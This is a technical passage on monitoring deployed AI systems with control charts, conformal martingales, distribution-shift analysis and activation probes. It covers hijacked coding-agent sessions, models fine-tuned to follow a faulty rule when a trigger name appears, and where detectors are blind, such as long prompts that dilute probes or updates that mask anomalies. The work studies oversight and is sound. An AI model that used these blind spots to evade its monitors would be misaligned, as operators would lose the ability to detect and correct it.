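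Vovk and colleagues reduce the losses by splitting the capital between three gamblers. One bets on small p-values, one bets on large p-values, and one doesn't bet. After each observation, they redistribute 1% of the capital among the three.

One test of this scheme used a dataset of wine quality scores. Models were trained to predict the scores of 1,000 white wines, and the martingale then ran on another 1,000 white wines, followed by red ones. With an alarm threshold of 100 and a neural network as the model, the median delay after the switch to red wines was 55 wines. Using absolute residuals instead of signed ones raised the delay to 88 wines, and with a support vector model it raised the delay from 156 to 720. Operators should therefore keep the sign, since a lasting change usually pushes residuals in one direction.

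The shortest delay, 29 wines, came from a score that measured only how far each wine's chemistry was from the nearest training example and did not use the residual. This score reacts to covariate shift, which may be harmless. Some later martingales adapt to covariate shift.

#### Two kinds of guarantee

A chart with an average run length of 931 will keep raising false alarms, about one every nine days if the operator runs 100 sessions a day. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that any chart with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. If the chance of ever raising a false alarm were below 100%, some runs would never end and the average run length would be infinite.

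A limit on the chance of any false alarm suits an alarm that shuts down the agent automatically. When the alarm instead prompts a person to check some logs, an average run length is a better fit, because the person can tolerate occasional false alarms and learns of real changes sooner.

A conformal martingale can provide either. Vovk and colleagues adapt the CUSUM by comparing the gambler's capital with its lowest earlier value, so past losses no longer matter. If the alarm is raised when the capital reaches c times that low, the average run length without a change is at least c. In the wine experiment with the neural network, this chart had a median delay of 55 wines even with c = 10,000. The plain martingale took just as long to reach a capital of 100, which suggests that its capital had typically fallen to about 0.01 before the red wines arrived.

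Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the older methods can still be slow to detect a change. The plain martingale's delay can grow in proportion to the number of observations before the change, and the CUSUM version's delay can grow with the square root of the target average run length. They start a new gambler at every observation and combine the results, so that both delays grow only logarithmically. With a target average run length of 10,000, their method also has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 observations.

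In a simulation, their method detected a shift of 1.2 standard deviations up to about 350 times as fast as the plain martingale. But the bet in that simulation was very aggressive, typically losing about 65% of its capital on each normal observation. A gentler bet would have had less to win back after the shift. Their proofs also assume independent observations, and a coding agent's outputs may not be independent.

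### When residuals depend on each other

Residuals are autocorrelated when each one helps predict the next. The coding agent's residuals would be autocorrelated if one user ran many sessions in a row on the same untidy codebase.

Given the differences between users assumed earlier, about one user in 30 averages at least 5 calls above the line in normal operation. If such a user runs 30 sessions in a row, the CUSUM will probably raise an alarm after about ten of them, just as it would after the model update. The martingale fails in the same way, because the user's p-values cluster near zero and a gambler who starts with 1 reaches 100 after about 20 sessions. Ville's inequality no longer applies, because sessions that arrive in blocks aren't exchangeable, and shuffling them would break up the blocks.

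Correlation between successive residuals makes the single-session alarm's false alarms cluster, but it doesn't change their rate, which depends only on the spread of single residuals. It does change the false-alarm rate of charts that add up residuals, such as the CUSUM, because it changes the variance of the sum. If each residual has a correlation of 0.3 with the next and the correlation fades geometrically, the variance of a long sum is 1.3/0.7 ≈ 1.9 times what it would be for independent residuals. The time between a CUSUM's false alarms shrinks much faster than the variance grows, so even this modest correlation shortens it several-fold.

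*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) suggests modelling known sources of variation, such as the seasons, and charting what remains. For the coding agent, the operator could do this by fitting separate intercepts for frequent users. The operator could also predict each residual from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, but this removes part of the change as well. If successive residuals have a correlation of 0.5, the prediction removes half of the 5 extra calls from the second session after the change onwards. The remaining 2.5 are only 0.58 standard deviations of the prediction errors, so the CUSUM's average delay rises from about 10 sessions to nearly 30. Alternatively, the operator can keep charting the original residuals and raise h, after replaying trusted sessions in their original order and counting the false alarms.

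A martingale has a further problem if the monitored system produces the scores and keeps learning, because the system's updates can change the scores even if its inputs don't change. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines what a guarantee based on exchangeability establishes in that case.

### Control charts on medical AI

Hospitals were early to use these charts on deployed models. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) followed a model that predicted whether a blood culture from an emergency patient would show an infection. The model ran at Amsterdam University Medical Centers from October 2021 to September 2022 and covered 3,035 visits, but doctors couldn't see its predictions. Each month the researchers charted its AUROC, two other measures of accuracy and several patient characteristics.

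The AUROC averaged 0.78, and all the accuracy measures stayed within their control limits. The share of patients admitted to hospital moved outside its limits, probably because the hospital was relaxing its COVID-19 rules. Schinkel and colleagues concluded that the model was stable and needed no recalibration, which is plausible, but the charts could have detected only a large decline. With about 250 visits a month and 13.4% positive cultures, each monthly AUROC depended on roughly 34 positive cases, and it ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without crossing a limit. A chart that tests single points takes about 44 points, or 44 months here, to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

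In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) compared a single-point chart with a CUSUM on simulated streams of medical images. Each stream had 100 images a day for 60 days, and the charts tracked the images' average similarity to the training data. In one stream, images from the wrong viewing angle made up at most 1% of CT scans in the first month and 3–5% in the second. The single-point chart flagged day 34 but few later days. The CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change, and its signal kept growing.

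In a stream of chest X-rays, other kinds of image rose to 2–4% from day 31. The CUSUM detected this the same day. The single-point chart did poorly on daily averages, which Zamzmi and colleagues say obscured the few unusual images, but three-standard-deviation limits worked well on individual images. The CUSUM also quickly detected children's X-rays among adults', but it gave false alarms before the change, which they attribute partly to older children's X-rays resembling those of adults. They describe h = 4 as a common setting. According to SAS's table, a two-sided CUSUM with that setting and k = 0.5 gives a false alarm every 168 points on average, or about a 16% chance of one in a month of daily points.

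Both studies relied on single numbers such as accuracy or similarity. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2023) instead charts a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it calculates internally for each input. The method ranks each new embedding by how central it is among those of training examples from the class the network predicted. It therefore doesn't require the correct answer or an assumed distribution.

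For *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues installed a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts and ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on 898 and 564 past images. For each finding a tool could report, they fitted a baseline that predicted the chance of a positive result from the patient's age and sex. One CUSUM added up the evidence that the odds of a positive result had doubled, and another added up the evidence that they had halved. They set each CUSUM's alarm limit so that about 5% of 5,000 simulated runs without a change gave a false alarm.

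Four findings produced signals, although neither vendor had updated its tool. Luis and colleagues didn't correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each chart, 40 charts would produce two false alarms on average. These results come from only one of the trusts, because the platform had deleted the other's raw data after 30 days. The study was retrospective, so it doesn't show how the charts perform in daily care, but Luis and colleagues cite reports of monitoring in routine radiology at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the imaging company Unilabs.

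### Faults that affect only some requests

A serious fault that affects only a small part of traffic may not show up in a chart of all traffic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

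The other two bugs arrived with software releases on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations.

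Averaging over all requests could have hidden the bugs, though Anthropic doesn't say it did. Suppose misrouting lowers the quality score of an affected answer by one standard deviation. When it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall average falls by 0.008 standard deviations, and the operator would have to score about 140,000 requests for that drop to be three times its standard error. If the operator scored only misrouted requests, nine would be enough, because the average would fall by a full standard deviation.

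A CUSUM has the same weakness. If 0.8% of the coding agent's sessions took 5 extra calls, the chart for all sessions would raise an alarm about every 870 sessions instead of every 931, which nobody would notice. A separate chart for the affected server would detect the change after about ten of that server's sessions, which would arrive within about 1,300 sessions overall.

Separate baselines require a log of the server, hardware and software version that actually handled each request, because a misrouting fault makes the actual route differ from the intended one. They also require trusted reference data for each route, which may not exist for combinations that should never occur, such as short requests on long-input servers. The operator can collect the missing data by regularly sending the same test prompts to every server, so that differences in users' tasks don't affect the comparison.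 Similarly, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and had developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

Separate charts also need the Bonferroni correction. If the operator runs 18 martingales and wants at most a 1% chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm, each needs a threshold of 1,800 instead of 100. With the 1.5 − p bet, the higher threshold adds about 14 sessions to the typical detection delay on the affected route. The baselines should stay fixed while the operator investigates, because a rolling baseline could absorb a fault that lasts for weeks.

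## Why distribution shift causes false alarms and missed anomalies

When a control chart detects a shift in the coding agent's residuals, the agent may have changed, or a new mix of tasks may have exposed a small error that was always in the fitted line.

### Two parts of the mean residual

Let b(x) be the number of calls the baseline predicts for a task with x files. Let f(x) be the true average for normal sessions of that size when the operator collected the reference data, and g(x) the true average now. Normal sessions with x files then have an average residual of g(x) − b(x). Adding and subtracting f(x), and averaging over the tasks that users bring now, gives

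mean residual = average of [f(x) − b(x)] + average of [g(x) − f(x)]

The difference f − b is the baseline's original error, and g − f is the change in the true relationship since then.

Covariate shift leaves g equal to f, so the mean residual stays at zero for any mix of tasks if the fitted line is right at every task size. A line with the wrong form is too high at some sizes and too low at others. Least squares makes these errors cancel over the reference data, but they may not cancel over a different mix of tasks.

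Concept shift changes g, and the reference data contain no information about g. A larger sample or a more flexible curve can bring b closer to f, but g − f stays the same. For example, the file-reading tool that raised the calls per file from four to six adds an average of 6 calls to tasks that name three files and 14 to tasks that name seven. To correct for this difference, the operator needs information from after the change.

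Even a mean residual of zero doesn't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate, because larger tasks may also have more scatter.

### A curve too slight to find

Suppose the true relationship bends slightly upwards, so that it differs from the line by

0.2 × ((x − 3)² − 2.25) calls

The 2.25 is the variance of x, so this difference averages zero over the reference data, and least squares still gives the line 6 + 4x. A three-file task takes 0.45 fewer calls than the line predicts, and a six-file task takes 1.35 more. Both amounts are small compared with the residual standard deviation of 5.

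The operator could look for the bend by adding a squared term to the fit. With 200 sessions, the standard error of its coefficient is about 0.11, so the expected t-statistic is 0.2/0.11, or about 1.8. The usual cutoff is about 2, so the test would miss the bend more than half the time. The operator would need about 480 sessions for an 80% chance of finding it.

Now suppose users start bringing larger tasks, and the mean rises from three files to seven with the same standard deviation of 1.5. The average of (x − 3)² becomes 4² + 2.25 = 18.25, so the mean residual is 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 calls. The curve is also steeper at this size, which raises the residual standard deviation from 5 to about 5.55. If we treat the new residuals as normal, the effects on 10,000 sessions with 10 anomalies that add 20 calls each are:

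| | Mean of 3 files | Mean of 7 files |
|---|---|---|
| Mean residual of normal sessions | 0 | 3.2 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.135% | about 1.7% |
| False alarms | 13.5 | about 167 |
| Anomalies caught | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Precision | 38% | about 5% |

The alarm catches slightly more anomalies because every session now has a higher residual, but reviewers have to read about eight times as many logs. If the relationship bent downwards by the same amount, the mean residual would be −3.2 and the detection rate would fall from 84% to about 63%. Covariate shift can therefore cause missed anomalies as well as false alarms.

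With the squared term included from the start, the fitted curve's average prediction for the new tasks would still be uncertain, because only about one of the 200 reference sessions has seven or more named files. The standard error would be about 2 calls.

The two parts of the mean residual can also cancel. If a model update cut 3.2 calls per session just as the larger tasks arrived, the mean residual would return to zero. A chart of averages would show no change, although both the tasks and the agent had changed. The extra scatter would keep the false-alarm rate at about 0.34%, two and a half times the intended rate.

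### A variable the baseline leaves out

Suppose the agent handles two types of task that the log doesn't distinguish. Type A averages 1 call below the line, and type B, which makes up 10% of sessions, averages 9 calls above it. The mean residual is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the line appears to fit. If type B grows to half of all sessions, the mean residual rises to 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 9 = 4 calls, even though neither type has changed and tasks name as many files as before.

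Whether this is covariate or concept shift depends on what the operator recorded. If the inputs include the task type, only the frequencies of the inputs have changed, which is covariate shift. If the operator recorded only the number of files, the average for a three-file task has risen from 18 calls to 22, which is concept shift.

The overall standard deviation of 5 gives a variance of 25, and the gap between the types accounts for 9 of it. The remaining variance of 16 gives a standard deviation of 4 within each type. If each type's residuals are normally distributed, the alarm at 15 calls flags 6.7% of ordinary type B sessions but only about one type A session in 30,000. The overall false-alarm rate rises from 0.67% to 3.3% as type B's share of sessions grows. Even the original 0.67% is five times the rate the operator expected, because the mixture of two types has a longer upper tail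 than a single normal distribution.

### An update that hides anomalies

A shift can also cause missed anomalies. If a model update makes the agent more efficient and cuts 8 calls from every session, a hijacked session with 20 extra calls is only 12 calls above the fitted baseline on average, 3 short of the threshold. The detection rate falls from 84% to 27%. An anomaly would have to add 28 calls to be as easy to detect as one that added 20 before the update.

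The alarm would seem to the operator to have improved. The false-alarm rate falls from one in 741 to about one in 470,000, because almost nothing except a real anomaly can reach the threshold. With ten anomalies in 10,000 sessions, precision rises from 38% to about 99%, but the alarm now misses about seven of the ten instead of fewer than two. Operators who judge a detector only by the alarms it raises can't see these misses. A CUSUM for downward changes would detect the update after about five sessions on average, but an operator who worries only about excess calls may not run one.

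### A new normal or widespread anomalies

Unlike in the examples so far, an operator usually doesn't know which sessions are normal. Suppose that one month 80% of sessions cluster around the line and 20% cluster around 20 calls above it. The second group might be a legitimate new type of task, or somebody might be hijacking one session in five. If files and calls have the same joint distribution in both cases, the operator can't use any residual, p-value or chart calculated from them to tell the cases apart.

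Whether or not the detector raises an alarm for a session in the upper group, its decision is wrong in exactly one of the two cases. Its error rates in the two cases therefore add up to at least 20%, so every detector has an error rate of at least 10% in at least one case.

More generally, deployment data are a mixture of normal outputs and anomalies:

deployment distribution = (1 − π) × normal distribution + π × anomaly distribution

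where π is the share of anomalies. If the operator assumes nothing about what normal outputs look like after a shift, every value of π fits the data. The whole distribution could be a new normal with π = 0, or it could consist entirely of anomalies with π = 1. Statisticians say that π is not identifiable. More data of the same kind would describe the mixture more precisely but would not reveal how to divide it. The operator needs outside information, such as labels for a few sessions or a reliable record of what changed.

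*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening activity falls, users may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a failed database join may have filled in zeros for users who are as active as ever, in which case the risk of leaving is unchanged. Many users with a recorded activity of zero would then stay subscribed, so the fault looks like concept shift even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

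The study simulated both causes on a public dataset and estimated the model's F1 score on the new records without using their labels. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed, so it gives more weight to old labelled records that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the recording changed, so it matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score.

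| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is right, but otherwise it does worse than assuming that the score hasn't changed.

Leest and colleagues estimate performance better by logging which pipeline operations failed and reproducing those failures on the old data. This still depends on observing the relevant change. In a simulated 12-week deployment, where labels arrived after 37 days, they missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred when the share of users who left nearly doubled, but they did not establish its cause.

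### What a single score can't detect

Even a test that uses the exact distribution of normal data can miss anomalies. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, for practically any test that reduces one observation to one score, some other distribution produces the same distribution of scores as normal data. If anomalies come from that other distribution, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the test is no better than guessing.

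In one example, normal data follow a round two-dimensional Gaussian, and the score is the logarithm of the probability density, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. Flipping the sign of one coordinate whenever the two have opposite signs moves all the points into two opposite quadrants. Their distances from the centre stay the same, so their scores do too.

The same problem can arise with the coding agent. Suppose a fault puts the agent above the fitted line on every task with more than three files and below it on every smaller task, by the usual amounts. The residuals would still be normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, and the Mahalanobis distances would not change, so neither alarm would go off more often. A batch of sessions would easily reveal the fault, because the correlation between task size and residual would rise from zero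 to 0.64. Zhang and colleagues' proof applies only to tests of one observation at a time, but these include any alarm that has to stop a single bad output.

### Why density-based detection fails

A natural way to detect unusual inputs is to estimate the probability density of normal data and flag inputs where it is low. In 2019, researchers reported that this can fail badly for images. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. For such pairs of datasets, flagging low densities works worse than chance.

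*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) offers one explanation, which is that a model's high-density region may not coincide with its typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall. For example, if a coin has a 75% chance of landing heads, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But nobody will see that sequence in practice, because nearly all sequences have about 750 heads. If this explanation is right, a detector should check whether an input is typical rather than whether its density is high.

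Zhang and colleagues find this implausible for the image datasets. If house numbers really had high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, the two kinds of image would overlap, and no method could separate them perfectly. A wrong model could then detect outliers better than the right one. They show this by treating one generative model as the true source of normal data and training a second model briefly on 40,000 of its samples. With photographs of celebrities as outliers, the true model had an AUROC of 0.96 and the worse model 0.98. They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Replacing one of its sequences with 750 heads by the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability.

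They attribute the failure to estimation error instead, and show that a small error is enough. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 possible outliers. A model wrongly assigns 1% of its probability to the outliers, spread evenly among them. Each outlier then has a probability of 1 in a million, compared with 0.99 in a million for each normal image, so the detector ranks every outlier as more normal than any normal image. But 99% of the images the model generates are still normal, and the average log-probability of normal images falls only from −13.816 to −13.826.

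The curved baseline fails in a similar way. Ordinary checks of fit give most weight to regions with plenty of reference data, so errors elsewhere barely affect the results, but those errors matter once deployment data fall there. Estimation error seems the better explanation for images too, since we wouldn't expect more photographs of animals and vehicles to include house numbers. But this explanation assumes that the two distributions don't overlap, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge nobody can test.

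### When anomaly detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that trains only on normal data is guaranteed to learn to detect anomalies. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible within a chosen family of classifiers as the training data grow. The error must approach that minimum at a guaranteed rate for every combination of normal data and anomalies under consideration. They proved that if those combinations are unrestricted, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial family of classifiers.

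In the coding agent, a normal session and a hijacked one can both have a residual of 14 calls, so the best threshold depends on how common anomalies are. If one session in 1,000 is an anomaly that adds 20 calls, a threshold of about 18.6 makes the fewest mistakes. If half are anomalies, the best threshold is 10, which misclassifies 2.3% of sessions, compared with about 20% at 18.6. An algorithm fitted only to normal sessions has no information about how common anomalies are, so it can't choose the right threshold in both cases.

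*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. Suppose an anomaly either adds 5 calls or removes 5. Ranking sessions from the highest residual to the lowest gives an AUROC of 0.76 for anomalies that add calls, and the reverse ranking gives 0.76 for anomalies that remove them. If both kinds are equally common, the best single ranking is by absolute residual, and its AUROC is only 0.64. An algorithm can't determine from normal data which of these rankings it will need.

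Removing the overlap doesn't always make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that for common neural-network detectors, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs are finite, but usually too numerous for this to help much in practice. They also found that a method based on nearest neighbours can learn to detect anomalies if a known gap separates them from normal data and the inputs lie within a bounded region. They did not determine when it is possible to detect anomalies that closely resemble normal data.

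In reply, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxed the definition of learnability. The algorithm must still succeed given enough data, but the amount it needs may depend on the unknown distribution, so nobody can state a sufficient sample size in advance. This makes several more cases learnable, but a lack of overlap between normal and anomalous inputs is still not enough by itself, because any finite sample leaves gaps between the normal examples. If the detector accepts inputs in the gaps, it may miss anomalies, and if it rejects them, it may flag most new normal inputs.

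Their proof also refuted a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the family of classifiers contains a perfect one and is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. The counterexample is a very simple family in which each classifier rejects a single number between 0 and 1 and accepts all the others.

Garov and Chaudhuri also showed that if α is the share of anomalies and the only assumption is that there is no overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). Never raising an alarm gives an error of α. If one in 1,000 cases is an anomaly, the lower bound is 0.0999% and the error from never raising an alarm is 0.1%, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than having no detector. The table shows how further assumptions help.

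| Assumptions | Eventually learnable? | Sufficient sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| A known minimum gap | yes | if normal data have a known maximum spread |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how sharply the density of normal data or anomalies can change | yes | if normal data have a known maximum spread |
| No overlap, and normal data fill a region without dents or holes | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
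| The same, and normal data have a density, so they can't pile up on the region's edge | yes | not in two or more dimensions |

When the gap between normal inputs and anomalies is known, the algorithm accepts any input within that distance of a normal training example and flags everything else. It never misses an anomaly, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the normal region.

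Detectors can still be useful under these theorems, which rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work well against every kind of anomaly. The coding agent's alarm catches 84% of anomalies that add 20 calls because the operator assumed that hijacking adds calls. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms.

The favourable results also assume that normal data keep the same distribution after training. A legitimate new type of task counts as out-of-distribution under these definitions, so a detector that flags it is working correctly. If the agent's tasks grow from three files to seven, a detector that flags everything far from its reference data may flag a large share of normal sessions.

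## Testing a detector under distribution shift

An operator can estimate an alarm's false-alarm rate by holding back a random sample of the reference data and counting how many of those sessions the alarm flags. This is a weak test, because the held-back sessions come from the same weeks, users and tools as the sessions used to fit the baseline. For the invented coding agent with the slightly curved relationship, a random hold-out would show a false-alarm rate near the intended 0.135%, but the rate would rise to about 1.7% once users brought tasks with seven files instead of three. To discover this rise before deployment, the operator has to include a shift in the test.

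### Ten years of network traffic

In *AnoShift*, an early test of this kind, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) used network traffic that Kyoto University recorded between 2006 and 2015 with 348 honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attackers. They fitted eleven anomaly detectors to data from 2006 to 2010, then tested them on other data from the same years, on data from 2011 to 2013, and on data from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the AUROC for five of the detectors.

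| Detector | What it treats as suspicious | Same years | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | distance from a learned centre | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Local outlier factor | sparser surroundings than its neighbours have | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Isolation forest | easy to separate with random cuts | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| COPOD | extreme values under a fitted copula | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
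| Autoencoder | hard for a neural network to reconstruct | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Ten of the eleven detectors scored at least 0.76 on the same years, but none did better than chance on 2014 and 2015. Most did much worse than chance, so they tended to rank normal connections as more suspicious than attacks. Dragoi and colleagues found that normal traffic had become very different from the training data by then, while the attacks had come to resemble the normal traffic of earlier years. One likely cause is that look-ups of internet addresses (DNS requests) rose from 4% of the traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

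Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so 89.5% of the records are attacks. A detector that flagged every record would have a precision of 89.5%, so the data are of little use for estimating precision on an ordinary network. They can still be used to measure how well a detector ranks attacks above normal traffic.

Image detectors have the same problem. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that new lighting, poses and backgrounds can make existing ones ineffective. It also reports that simple adaptations of methods that make classifiers robust to such changes did not work well, because there were no labelled anomalies to train on.

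### Baselines on a model's internal activations

A baseline can describe a neural network's activations, the numbers it calculates internally on the way to an output, as well as the output itself. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2022, uses activations to judge whether an output came about in the usual way. As *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the problem, a defender has a trained model and a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally, and must decide for each new input whether the output comes from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it.

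An anomaly detector could help when people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. The model might reason correctly on the easy questions but switch to a faulty rule on some hard ones, and nobody could tell from the answers alone.

#### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea by fine-tuning eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, which made 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. For example, under Bob's rules, an addition is true only if the first digit of the result is one too high, and a city's longitude determines whether it is in the Northern hemisphere.

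The reference data were Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. At each layer, Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations to predict whether Alice would answer "true". The detector learned how the probes' outputs normally vary together and scored each new case by its Mahalanobis distance from that pattern. It then had to distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. With probes trained on labelled answers, the AUROC averaged about 0.94. It was close to 1 on almost all the datasets where the models clearly behaved differently as Bob than as Alice.

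A detector can have a high AUROC but a bad threshold. Suppose a shift adds 10 calls to every session of the coding agent, normal or hijacked. If hijacking adds another 20 calls, the AUROC is 0.998 both before and after the shift, because all the scores rise by the same amount. But the alarm at 15 calls now flags 16% of normal sessions, up from 0.135%. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be hard when the detector has seen only easy questions and has to accept correct answers to hard ones.

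#### New names and harder questions

The names were another weakness because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could do well just by flagging any prompt without "Alice". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for characters who follow the faulty rule. The trusted data contained easy questions and four names from the first group, while the test data contained hard questions and twelve other names from each group. Normal test cases therefore differed from the trusted data in both name and difficulty, as a legitimate session from a new user might.

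The extra names did not improve detection on any dataset except modular addition, and made it much worse on many, when the detector used Mahalanobis distance on the activations of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The original test probably measured, in part, how well a detector recognises a name.

The table shows the average AUROC of three detectors in the harder test.

| Score | Data available to the detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
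|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | trusted data and unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor | trusted data only | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | trusted data only | 0.816 | 0.741 |

Quantum entropy gives extra weight to distance in directions where the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues call this an offline method. It suits an operator who can collect a batch of outputs and check it for problems afterwards, but not one who has to catch the first anomaly as it happens. Anomalies were also common in the test batch. If they made up one case in 1,000, most of the extra variation would probably come from the ordinary shift, and the method's advantage might disappear.

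The averages hide large differences between tasks. On Llama, the average over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for each of five arithmetic tasks and between 0.42 and 0.53 for each of five others. On three of those others, the model had not learned to behave differently as Bob, so there was nothing to detect. On the other two, which asked about city populations and whether a review was positive or negative, the model had learned to do so, but detection was still close to chance.

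Running several detectors may not help much. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor across datasets and layers, so the two methods tended to fail on the same ones. The correlation was only 0.60 with a detector that used estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. But simply combining those estimates with the activations did not improve detection.

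#### When the answers change too

Johnston and colleagues wanted to vary the difficulty of the questions, but in two datasets they also changed which answer was usually correct. In SciQ, a set of science questions, "true" was correct for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The city-population questions had a similar imbalance. A detector fitted to such data has almost no normal examples where the answer is "false", so it may respond to the answer instead of the process that produced it.

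Detection on SciQ was poor even where the activations for the two kinds of character were well separated, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that the imbalance contributed. But the detectors for Mistral still averaged 0.909 on the population questions, so the effect of such an imbalance is hard to predict. A tester can at least check for one by comparing the share of each answer in the reference and test data.

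Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and tests. This seems fair, since the quirks were artificial, their triggers were simple, and the results still ranged from perfect to no better than chance.

### Production probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), its researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike a baseline fitted only to normal data, these probes also learn from labelled attacks. They add little computation because the model calculates the activations anyway.

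Training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The test included short requests buried in entire code repositories. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a detector, instructing it to classify each prompt.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
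|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum probe (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

All four probes look reasonable on short prompts, so testing only on those would not have revealed the failures on long ones. The linear and attention probes average over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can dilute a harmful request. The maximum probe relies on the highest-scoring tokens. It catches every long attack but also flags most ordinary long prompts, probably because a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly. The selected probe takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens and largely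 avoids both failures.

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on a validation set that differed from the test set. For example, none of the ordinary short prompts in the validation set were about coding, but all of those in the test set were. They weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

They also tested hard negatives, which are harmless cases that look like attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of the short ones, about ten times its rate for ordinary short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%, nearly 50 times its rate for ordinary prompts.

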